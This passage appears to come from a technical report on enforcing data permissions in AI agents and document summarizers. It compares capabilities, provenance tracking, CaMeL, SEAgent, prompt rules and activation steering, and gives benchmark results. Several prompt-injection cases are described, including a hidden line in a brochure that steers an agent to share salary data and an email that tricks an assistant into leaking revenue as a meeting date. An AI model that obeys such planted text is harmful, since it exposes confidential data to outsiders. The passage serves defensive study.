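Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents working with files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, it might show the command `python3 setup.py` without showing what the script would do.

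Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. They showed 80 volunteers a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, with 20 people using each version of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
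| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

More information clearly helped, although people also approved slightly fewer safe requests. The benefit of rearranging the information is less certain, because the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Someone who sees one bad request a month would probably do worse, because half of the requests here were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert.

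Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked them only 39.6% of the time. This group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as allowing a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But people in this group also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages.

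For the salary list, the choice of approver matters as much as the wording of the prompt. Ana would approve her own request, and Ben, if he was busy, might approve a share that the white line had started. The request should go to whoever is responsible for the list, and the prompt should state that salary data would leave the company. If the rules already block outside addresses, that person will receive few requests and have more time to read each one.

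## Tracking where data and instructions came from

Whoever is asked to approve sharing the salary list would decide more easily if the approval prompt showed that the idea came from a brochure. A check on tool calls can't provide this information because it examines what a call would do, not whose text led to it. Other defences target premise 2, that text can determine the service's actions, by restricting what text can refer to or by tracking where it came from.

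### Handing over one file

Suppose Ana clicks "summarize" on the travel policy, and her application gives the summarizer a capability for that file only. In this version the summarizer has no account at the document store, so even if someone plants an instruction in the policy, the model has no way to refer to the salary list.

Miller and colleagues identify two relevant properties of capability systems. "No designation without authority" means whatever names a resource also carries permission to use it. A file name lacks this property, since anyone can type "salaries" whether or not they may open the file. "No ambient authority" means a program must select a permission each time it uses one. The summarizer's software doesn't do this with its shared service account.

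If a resource's name always includes the permission to use it (a property called "no designation without authority"), the system also has no ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply without the program selecting them. Every request has to name its resource, and naming it selects the permission. A system with no ambient authority can still keep names and permissions separate. For example, a program might have to choose a permission for each request but accept the resource's name from a caller who lacks access to it. The program could then use its own permission to access that resource for the caller.

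Ana's application can also withdraw access when the job is done. It gives the summarizer a reference to a small forwarding program instead of a direct reference to the file. The program passes requests on to the file until the application switches it off. If the summarizer has shared the reference with a mail agent, the mail agent loses access too.

The reference should not be text that the model can copy. Miller and colleagues note that when a capability is just a string of characters, anyone who can send data can also send capabilities. A secret web link is such a string, and a planted instruction could make the model paste it into an email. It is safer for ordinary software to hold the reference and show the model a placeholder, such as "file 1", that works only in Ana's session.

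### Attacks that name no file

Capabilities work well when the attacker has to name the target, as Hardy's customer did by typing "BILL". Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Their proof required an exact definition of a program free from such attacks.

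They model a program with a gap where the attacker's code can go. Let E[a] be the program with attacker's code a in the gap, and E[a](r) the value in memory location r when it finishes. Let A[a] be the attacker's code running alone, with only the attacker's permissions. All runs start from the same memory. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every a and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

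- No adversary control: for every a′, E[a′](r) = E[a](r)
- Direct adversary write: for some a″, A[a″](r) = E[a](r)

So either the attacker's code does not affect the value in r, or the attacker could have put that value there without help. Hardy's compiler meets neither condition, because the contents of the billing file depended on what the customer submitted, and the customer had no permission to write them.

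Now suppose the summarizer publishes its Monday digest on a staff page, using a capability to edit that page. The recruiter can't edit the page, but he can write in his brochure that all staff must register for courses at a certain address, and the summarizer may repeat this in the digest. He has then determined part of the page's contents without naming the page or supplying a capability. Rajani and colleagues call this a value attack and compare it to SQL injection through a web server. In another of their examples, the program supplies both possible values, 41 and 42, and the attacker only influences which one it writes to a protected location.

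Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are sufficient, but only under the strong assumption that neither the trusted code nor the initial memory contains a capability to anything the attacker wants to change but can't. The summarizer could then hold no capability to the digest page or the usage log. They concede that such restrictions make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

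Provenance tracking requires weaker assumptions. It labels each value with the trust level of the least trusted party whose data influenced it. Before a write, it compares that label with the trust level of the location's owner. Text from the brochure would have a low label, so the software would refuse to write it to the staff page. Rajani and colleagues analyze two versions. If the software tracks only direct influences, such as copying, the proof still requires that the trusted code contain no capability of the kind described above, but it relaxes the assumption about memory. If the software also tracks influence through branches, such as the choice between 41 and 42, it prevents all the attacks without either assumption.

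Full tracking also stops some harmless programs, including one example with no attacker. Some influence is legitimate. A compiler's bill should depend on the size of the customer's program, and the usage log should record what Ana asked for. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers endorse specific code, which exempts it from both the check and the definition. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in endorsed code.

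### From writing to reading

The definition of an attack covers only writes. In the formal model, code may read anything it holds a read capability for. Ana's question about salaries changes no file except the log, so it wouldn't count as an attack, and none of the proofs shows that tracking would keep the salary list from her.

The results carry over fairly directly to sharing and emailing, which change something outside the model. If a recipient's address came from the brochure, the software can refuse to share or send, because an untrusted value would determine a sensitive action. The warning about capabilities also seems to apply to reading. If the summarizer keeps a capability to the salary list so that it can serve Ben, Ana's words might lead the model to use that capability for her, even though she never had one herself.

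The labels are harder to apply to AI models. Software can protect a page from false text by stopping untrusted data from flowing in, but to protect salaries it has to stop confidential data from reaching people who may not read it, so each value needs a second label that lists its permitted readers. The model of Rajani and colleagues also uses simple commands, for which software can work out exactly which values influenced which, whereas a language model's answer may depend on any word in its input.

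### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes its design, which builds on Willison's proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

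If Ana asks for a list of spring courses to go to her manager, the program might be:

```
passages = search_documents("spring courses")
courses = quarantined_model("List the spring courses", passages)
send_email(to=anas_manager, body=courses)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines of the program before anything opens the brochure. When the quarantined model reads the white line in the brochure, it can't search for salaries or send mail. It might return a false list of courses, but the program will still make one search and send one email to Ana's manager.

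Ji and colleagues point out that the values passed into a plan can change even when its steps are fixed. If Ana asks the summarizer to email the travel policy to whoever runs the travel desk, the program has to take the address from the policy. If an attacker has planted a false address there, the program follows the planned steps exactly and sends the file to the attacker.

CaMeL has a second layer for such cases. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and runs policies that check these tags before each tool call. A policy might block mail to an address taken from a document that an outsider could have edited. That would stop the attack, but also Ana's request when the address is genuine. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks some policies against the whole program before it runs, so the planner can repair a bad plan first.

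The planner treats the user's requests as trusted, so if Ana asks for the salary list, it will write a program that fetches the list. The reader tags could still protect the list, but a policy that is checked only at tool calls might not apply to the answer shown on Ana's screen.

#### Results on newer models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent assigns parts of each job to others. The tests covered five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. CaMeL's policies were turned off, so the results reflect only the separation of planning from reading. On average, the attacker's goal succeeded in 12.9% of attacked tasks without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these tests can't show how much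 CaMeL would help it against better attacks.

The remaining 0.2% came from handovers between agents. One agent may treat a web page as untrusted data but include part of it in a message to another agent, which reads the whole message as its user's request. The summarizer could pass the white line to a mail agent this way, even if both used CaMeL. No attack succeeded once Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data separately and prevented the instructions from depending on anything a tool returned.

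CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, though by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, and stronger models appear to be better at this.

Turning on the policies reduces task completion further. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policies, it completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with one model and 70.8% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with either. Few attacks succeeded even without policies. In the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them. A bank might accept the lower completion rate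 for that added protection, but a summarization service probably wouldn't.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar drawback on newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses another model to detect attacks, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be only two attacks. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be explained by the small number of cases.

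Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" if Ben earns less than 50,000. Otherwise, the variable stays "yes" with no restriction on who may read it, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Anyone who reads it can then learn that Ben earns at least 50,000. Rajani and colleagues' full version tracks this kind of influence through branches. To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues built their own system and had a computer check the proof that secrets don't reach public outputs.

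### SEAgent: rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' own defence, SEAgent, lets the agent read and act as usual, without a plan made in advance. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of where information has gone. The points are users, agents, tools and databases. An arrow from a database to an agent means the agent has read from the database, and an arrow from an agent to a tool means the agent is calling the tool. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph against a set of rules.

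The rules depend on labels that builders assign beforehand. A tool has five:

- Object: local, external or physical
- Action: read, write or execute
- Sensitivity: low, moderate or high
- Integrity of its output: trusted or unfiltered
- Privacy of its output: general or personal

Databases have labels for integrity and privacy, and agents have one for integrity. One of the rules looks like this:

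```
Goal  deny
Path  db:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule  A.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity != "LOW"
```

The rule blocks a call to any tool above low sensitivity if information from an unfiltered database may have led to that call. The asterisk stands for whatever comes between the database and the call.

The summarizer's index is unfiltered because it includes outsiders' documents, such as the brochure. Sending email has moderate sensitivity. When Ana asks about spring courses, SEAgent draws arrows to the summarizer from both Ana and the index. If the white line then leads the model to email the recruiter, the path runs from the index through the summarizer to the email tool. This path matches the rule, so SEAgent blocks the call.

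The same rule would stop Ana from emailing the list of courses to her manager, because that email follows the same path. Builders could change "deny" to "ask", so that the user decides, or add a condition on the recipient's address. Labelling the index as trusted would let Ana's email through, but it would also let the recruiter's through.

SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so builders using it must foresee each dangerous path. ScopeGate, by contrast, denies any tool missing from its rules. If Ana asks SEAgent's summarizer for the salary list, it only has to retrieve passages and write an answer, so the rule above doesn't apply. A better rule about paths couldn't solve this either, because the rules can refer to agents, tools and databases but not to users. SEAgent keeps each user's history separate, but its rules can't let Ben read a file while refusing Ana.

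#### Attack success and cost

In Ji and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against SEAgent. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central model makes a plan and each tool runs separately under its own model. When the researchers planted instructions in a database, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of harm. Attacks on IsolateGPT succeeded 43% to 55% of the time if the text reached the central model. SEAgent's rules intervened about as often as attacks had succeeded on the unprotected agent, so the model was still attempting the planted instructions and the rules were stopping it.

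The 0% figure applies to text planted in tool results and databases. For confused deputies, Ji and colleagues give only the smart-lock case, in which SEAgent refused to unlock the door because the request came through an unverified search agent.

They measured the cost on a set of ordinary tasks. Correctness is the share of tool calls that matched the expected ones.

| Measure | Tools needed | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
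|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correctness | 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correctness | 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Time per task | 1 | 10.80 s | 21.98 s | 9.00 s |
| Time per task | 2 | 10.43 s | 34.08 s | 11.16 s |
| Time per task | 3 or more | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

SEAgent did much better than IsolateGPT and about as well as an agent with no defence. These runs did not include the component that carries information from one request to the next. In a separate test with that component on, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent, and tasks with one or two tools took about three times as long.

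SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted would prevent this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also let an attacker's edit influence a health record. SEAgent may have made so few mistakes partly because the test tasks rarely combine outside text with sensitive actions, which Ana's requests often do.

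The labels can also be wrong. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people correct them. The model and the people agreed least about sensitivity. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low-sensitivity, so any rule that exempts low-sensitivity tools would have exempted it. People rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites.

### When a summary inherits every restriction

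Summaries are a problem for all these systems, as they were for access lists, because the cautious rule treats everything in a model's input as a source. *APPA* (2026) applies this rule to trust as well as to readers. A label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read a text and t is how far the system trusts it. Combining two texts gives:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

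The first part is the rule for stored summaries, and the second makes the result only as trustworthy as the less trusted text.

Suppose Ana asks the summarizer to compare the brochure's prices with her department's training budget and email the result to her manager. Thirty people may read the budget. Anyone may read the brochure, but the brochure has low trust. The comparison therefore has thirty permitted readers and low trust. If the manager is one of the thirty, the email should be allowed. But if the software keeps a single label for the whole conversation, everything the model writes after reading the brochure has low trust, including the manager's address, which Ana typed herself. A rule against untrusted addresses would then block her email. The label also can't become less restrictive later in the conversation, because further reading can only remove permitted readers and lower trust.

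CaMeL avoids this problem by labelling each value separately, so the address keeps the label of Ana's request. Separate labels don't help with the comparison, which does mix two sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls the cautious rule sound but possibly too conservative. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), how labels should pass through a language model remains an open problem.

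Some researchers try to identify which sources influenced an answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the influential messages and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer is about as useful and can have a less restrictive label. This seems the safest way to relax the rule, because the model never sees the omitted sources when it writes the final text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead attaches a label only where a source causally contributed to the result, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Builders then have to choose a confidence threshold, and a source that the system misses loses its protection.

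*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. Such labels might work for an average over thousands of records, but they are less suitable for the salary list, where a single number can be all the information that needs protecting.

Relaxing the labels can also leave confidential information unprotected. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a model rewrites "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" twice and ends with "Improved login security". A system that looks for the project's name would drop the confidentiality label, although the sentence still describes the same work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the strict rule and adds a separate model that compares the proposed output with the protected records, which can catch a paraphrase that a search for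 matching words would miss. But that model can make mistakes, and it has to read the records, including any instructions planted in them.

Garby and colleagues prefer to make exceptions explicit. The planner in their agent, Randori, may endorse a particular use of untrusted data, such as taking an address from the travel policy, but only before reading any of that data, so instructions planted in it can't prompt an exception. On the banking tasks, the share completed was higher with endorsement, rising from 62.5% to 75% with one model and from 54.2% to 64.6% with another, though with only 48 runs each these gains could be due to chance. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

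Both successes involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking can show that the payee came from the file, but that is what the user had asked for. A check outside the model could still refuse the payment if the payee was not on a list the company had approved in advance.

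## Asking the model itself to respect permissions

Builders can also try to make premise 2 false by instructing or training the model to refuse requests that exceed the caller's permissions. The easiest way is to add a line such as "show users only their own files" to the system prompt, which holds the builders' standing instructions.

### A line in the system prompt

Suppose the summarizer still uses its shared account and Ana asks for the salary list. The store returns the passages, and only that line discourages the model from repeating them. The line is a request that nothing enforces, and it reaches the model as text, just like her question and the salaries. It also doesn't tell the model which files are Ana's, so the model would need a list of her 600 documents or a label on every passage to follow it correctly.

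Uppala (2026) tested a stricter instruction on three models in *Prompts Don't Protect*. In each of 200 tasks, an agent was allowed to use tools from one area, such as analytics, but the tool that best fitted the request belonged to another, such as payments. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Prompt lists the permitted tools and forbids all others | Software removes the forbidden tools |
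|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool it isn't shown, and the software checks each call again in case the model invents a tool name. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 still chose a forbidden tool in 22% of tasks where the user falsely claimed authority, for example by posing as the chief financial officer.

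These rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because Uppala required the models to pick a tool, so they couldn't refuse. A second test dropped that requirement and used 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call for 99 of them, but Qwen made none for only 35 and Llama for only 13. A builder would have to test each model to learn how well it obeys such a list.

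Newer models follow such instructions better, though not perfectly. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures how well models keep to higher-priority instructions when other text conflicts with them. On controlling disclosure, GPT 5.4 scored 95.5%, up from 78.7% for GPT 5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.0%. On respecting limits to what the model may do, GPT 5.4 scored 100% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6%. Models are more likely to violate permissions when the task is harder. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), models wrote database queries under rules about each user's role and broke the rules more often as a query combined more tables.

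### Documents in the model's weights

So far the builders could protect the salary list by keeping it out of the model's input. Suppose they instead fine-tune the model, continuing its training on all 10,000 company documents. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The builders might do this to teach the model the company's vocabulary and make each request shorter and cheaper.

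When Ana asks what Ben earns, the model can now answer from its weights. The store receives no request, so it can't apply her permissions, and there is no tool call to check. Provenance tracking would have to count all 10,000 documents as sources of every answer, so under the cautious rule almost nobody could read any answer. Deleting the salary list from the store wouldn't help either, because the weights would stay the same.

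*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) warns that access controls "can completely break down" when such a model serves people with different permissions. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to Ana's, in which an employee outside the personnel department uses a model fine-tuned on pay policies. The model can leak a document by paraphrasing what it learned from it.

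Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft also explain why common protections fall short. A filter on outgoing text can look for patterns such as account numbers, but it can't tell whether an answer draws on a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. But a pay policy may appear in hundreds of related files, and hiding all of them would take so much noise that the model would be of little use.

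### Chain-of-Authorization: deciding before answering

Several research groups have therefore tried to build permissions into the model's own behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write out a permission decision before it answers:

1. Software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt and attaches labels to any tools and retrieved passages.
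2. The model writes which permissions the request needs.
3. It writes which permissions the user has.
4. It writes whether they match.
5. It answers if they do, and otherwise apologizes and refuses.

If Ana asks about salaries, the model should write that answering requires the personnel label, that Ana doesn't have it, and that it must refuse. The training examples include users with the right labels, users with the wrong labels, and members of the public with no labels.

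Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on five datasets. Two of these, WMDP and MMLU, test knowledge held in the weights. WMDP contains questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects. Two more datasets contain labelled passages, and the fifth covers actions on a phone. They compared their method with others, including ordinary fine-tuning, a separate classifier that identified the permission each question needed, separate models for each permission, and SudoLM, an earlier method that uses permission labels without the written reasoning.

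Accuracy on permitted questions dropped by varying amounts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.8% of the WMDP questions correctly, compared with 68.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 62.9%, and Mistral 7B's fell by 10.3 percentage points.

The next table shows how often the models failed to refuse WMDP questions that the user had no permission to ask, when no one tried to trick the models.

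| Model | Wrong label, SudoLM | Wrong label, new method | Public user, SudoLM | Public user, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 0.14% | 3.67% | 6.54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.64% | 0.14% | 9.25% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.50% | 0% | 17.82% | 0% |

The test had about 730 questions, so 0.14% is one question and 6.54% is about 48. Attempts to trick the models hardly changed the rates for users with the wrong label, which stayed at or below 0.27%. But Qwen's rate for public users reached 9.12% under one attack. Qwen was least reliable with the callers who had the fewest permissions, and for the summarizer those callers would be anonymous help desk visitors.

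Li and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained the word "Sorry", so a wrong answer without the word counted as a breach, and a correct answer that included it would have counted as safe. Much of the knowledge was also not private, since Llama answered 48% of the WMDP questions correctly before any fine-tuning. The results show that a model can learn to follow labels, but they are weaker evidence that it can withhold the contents of documents it was trained on.

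Li and colleagues also tested whether the written decision controls the answer. They took questions the user was entitled to ask and inserted a false statement into the model's reasoning, such as a claim that the permissions did not match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%. The reported interventions only pushed the model toward refusal, whereas an attacker would want to plant a statement that the permissions match.

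### PERMIT: adjusting the model's internal state

The second method uses the model's activations instead of asking it to write anything about permissions. Activations are long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces to represent the text so far. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question and document with and without instructions about the user's permissions, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences were concentrated in a few directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, where an activation has 4,096 numbers, 17 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences.

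PERMIT learns 32 such directions and a separate adjustment for each permission level. At one layer, it replaces the activation h with:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψₖ(Rh) − Rh)

Here R extracts the part of h that lies along the 32 directions, and ψₖ adjusts that part for permission level k. Rᵀ converts the change back to the full list of numbers, and α controls its strength. Sun and colleagues set α to 0.5. In the more successful of two versions, ψₖ(z) = Wₖz + bₖ, where training determines Wₖ and bₖ. The model's weights stay fixed, so software can switch from Ben's level to Ana's by loading a different W and b.

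Sun and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 16,000 hospital documents, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each. A user who asks for a patient's details should get only a general statement at the lowest level, and also the name, address and identity number at the highest. Leakage is the share of answers that contained a restricted detail. F1 measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the permitted details, with 1 as a perfect score.

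| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet (earlier steering method) | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When users pretended to be administrators, leakage on Llama was 14.0% with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with PERMIT.

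PERMIT clearly beat the prompt, but the test measured leakage by matching strings, so a paraphrase of a restricted detail could be missed. The hospital records also had named fields with known permission levels, so ordinary code could have prevented that leak by removing the identity number before the record reached the model. And because the restricted details were in the model's input, the results provide little evidence about secrets that fine-tuning has put in the weights.

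### Activation-Space Anchored Access Control: steering toward a permitted region

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to steer activations without any training. The software first runs sample questions for each department and averages the resulting activations to get that department's anchor. When a request arrives, it measures how far the request's activations are from the anchor for the user's department at several layers, then combines those distances into a risk score.

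Two thresholds determine what happens next. Below the lower one, the model answers normally. Above the upper one, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activation at each chosen layer:

h′ = h + α(cₚ − h) − β Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

Here cₚ is the anchor for the user's department, and each cⱼ is the anchor for a department whose information the user isn't allowed to see. The first term pulls the activation toward the permitted anchor and the second pushes it away from the others. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.6 for α and only 0.02 for β, because a stronger push didn't reliably reduce violations.

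The test of the method used 11,000 invented company questions involving five departments. The violation rate reflects how often restricted terms appeared in the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a user got past the restrictions by impersonating someone else.

| Model | Violations: no rules | Rules in prompt | Steering | Attack success: rules in prompt | Steering |
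|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that steering cut violations by up to 86.5%, but that figure is relative to a prompt with no permission rules, and the starting rate was already low. Compared with a prompt that included the rules, steering cut violations by about half on Qwen, two-thirds on Llama and 85% on Gemma. The attack results matter more for someone like Ana, who wants the salary list, and roughly one attack in eleven still worked.

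An anchor for each department also fits the summarizer poorly, because Ana's 600 documents don't match a department's and her immediate colleagues may have slightly different lists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle where permissions overlap, and that it doesn't track the information a user accumulates over a longer conversation.

### What a small failure rate means

Suppose one of these methods gets the summarizer's failure rate down to 1%, and callers make 5,000 forbidden requests a month, most of them innocently. The expected number of disclosures is 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 a month. Some may reveal nothing important, but the company can't take back the ones that do.

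A caller who keeps trying is more likely to succeed than one who tries once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, Ana has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. At the 10% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen under attack, she needs seven. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but she can learn from each refusal what to change. The builders could lock her out after a few refusals, but that control would be outside the model.

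### Should the model be the enforcer?

Uppala and Bhatt and colleagues argue that a refusal that works only with some probability is not access control. The store gives Ana the same answer however she phrases her request, but a model's refusal depends on its input, part of which comes from the person it is supposed to restrain. Ordinary code can fail too, as ScopeGate did when it let through a payment of NaN. But a programmer can fix that bug for every later request, whereas more training only changes how often a model fails.

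Li and colleagues object that external filters are too rigid and are cut off from the model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues add that a filter on documents or fields can't control how a model recombines what it has read or what it infers. For example, Ana is allowed to read every document that hints at the planned closure of her office, so such a filter wouldn't stop the model from inferring the closure and telling her. Only something that understands the documents could notice that an answer reveals the plan.

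Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, provide evidence for both sides. They told eleven models how precisely they could reveal a personal detail. For instance, a model might know that someone was born in San Francisco but have permission to name only the country. Of the violations, 62% were answers such as "California", which break the limit without containing the secret itself, so a search for "San Francisco" would miss them. Yet none of the models kept to the limit reliably, even though they had been told what it was.

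The experiments also don't fully support the argument from understanding. PERMIT's test searched for restricted strings, and the steering method's violation rate counted restricted terms. Zhang and colleagues say one likely failure of their method is combining information across departments. None of the three methods has yet been shown to prevent the kind of inference that supposedly makes a model necessary.

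A model that understands permissions may still miss a leak. In an attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe, an outsider emails an employee to arrange a meeting and hides in the email an instruction for the employee's AI assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. The date looks ordinary, so the employee sends the reply, and a model that checked it would probably miss the leak too. Bhatt and colleagues would prevent this by checking, before the model reads a document, that everyone in the exchange, including the outsider, is allowed to read it.

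Developers can use a model to interpret text and leave the decision to code. Fujita and colleagues score their benchmark this way. One model reads an answer and reports which place the answer reveals, without seeing the original request or the true birthplace. Ordinary code then finds that place in a hierarchy of cities, states and countries and compares its level with the limit. The summarizer's builders could have a second model report what a draft answer reveals, then use code to apply the company's rules.

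The second model would still make mistakes, and how much they could reveal depends on the other controls in place. A missed inference might reveal the office closure even if the store has already limited the search to Ana's 600 documents, but a mistake can reveal anything in 10,000 documents if the model is the only barrier. Sun and colleagues likewise present PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls, with no formal guarantee.

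### Separate models and adapters

When secrets are in a model's weights, the alternative to having the model refuse is to control who may use those weights. Bhatt and colleagues propose letting a person use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Ana then can't extract anything from the model that she couldn't have read in the store.

The rule forces a choice between more documents and more users. Suppose again that Ana may read 600 documents and Ben 900, with 500 in common. A model for both can learn from only those 500. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination of users and documents that gives the most user-document pairs. Here they would choose the shared model, which has 2 × 500 = 1,000 pairs, compared with 900 for a model that serves only Ben. Finding the best combination in a large company is computationally hard, so they test each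 access list that already exists in the store as a possible group of users. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's data. If someone later loses access to one of the training documents, the company has to withdraw the model from that person or retrain it.

A company can build separate versions of a model more cheaply with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays unchanged. It can store one adapter for each permission group and load the right one for each request. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, train one adapter on the original data and another on data from which software has removed personal details. The system uses the first adapter only if the input starts with a valid secret key, and otherwise uses the second. Because the model reads from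 left to right and the selection depends only on the first position, nothing a user types afterwards can change it. In their tests, the system always chose the correct adapter. A stolen key would still work until the company revoked it, and an authorized employee could still misuse one.

People who belong to several groups need several adapters at once. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) merged the adapters for each user's permitted subjects and found that they interfered with one another. A more elaborate merging method did no better than averaging. A test for recognizing which subjects the adapters had learned from scored about 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the researchers don't regard the method as strict isolation. However, the test looked for traces of the adapters in use, and its score doesn't show that an adapter that isn't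 loaded can leak.

Another design keeps public and private knowledge in one set of weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a secret key rearranges about 5% of a model's weights to unlock private knowledge. A small model learned facts, including salaries, from 400 invented biographies, and it recalled all of those facts with the key and none without it. The method is mainly useful for models that anyone can download, and it requires training a model from scratch, which few companies would do for a summarizer.

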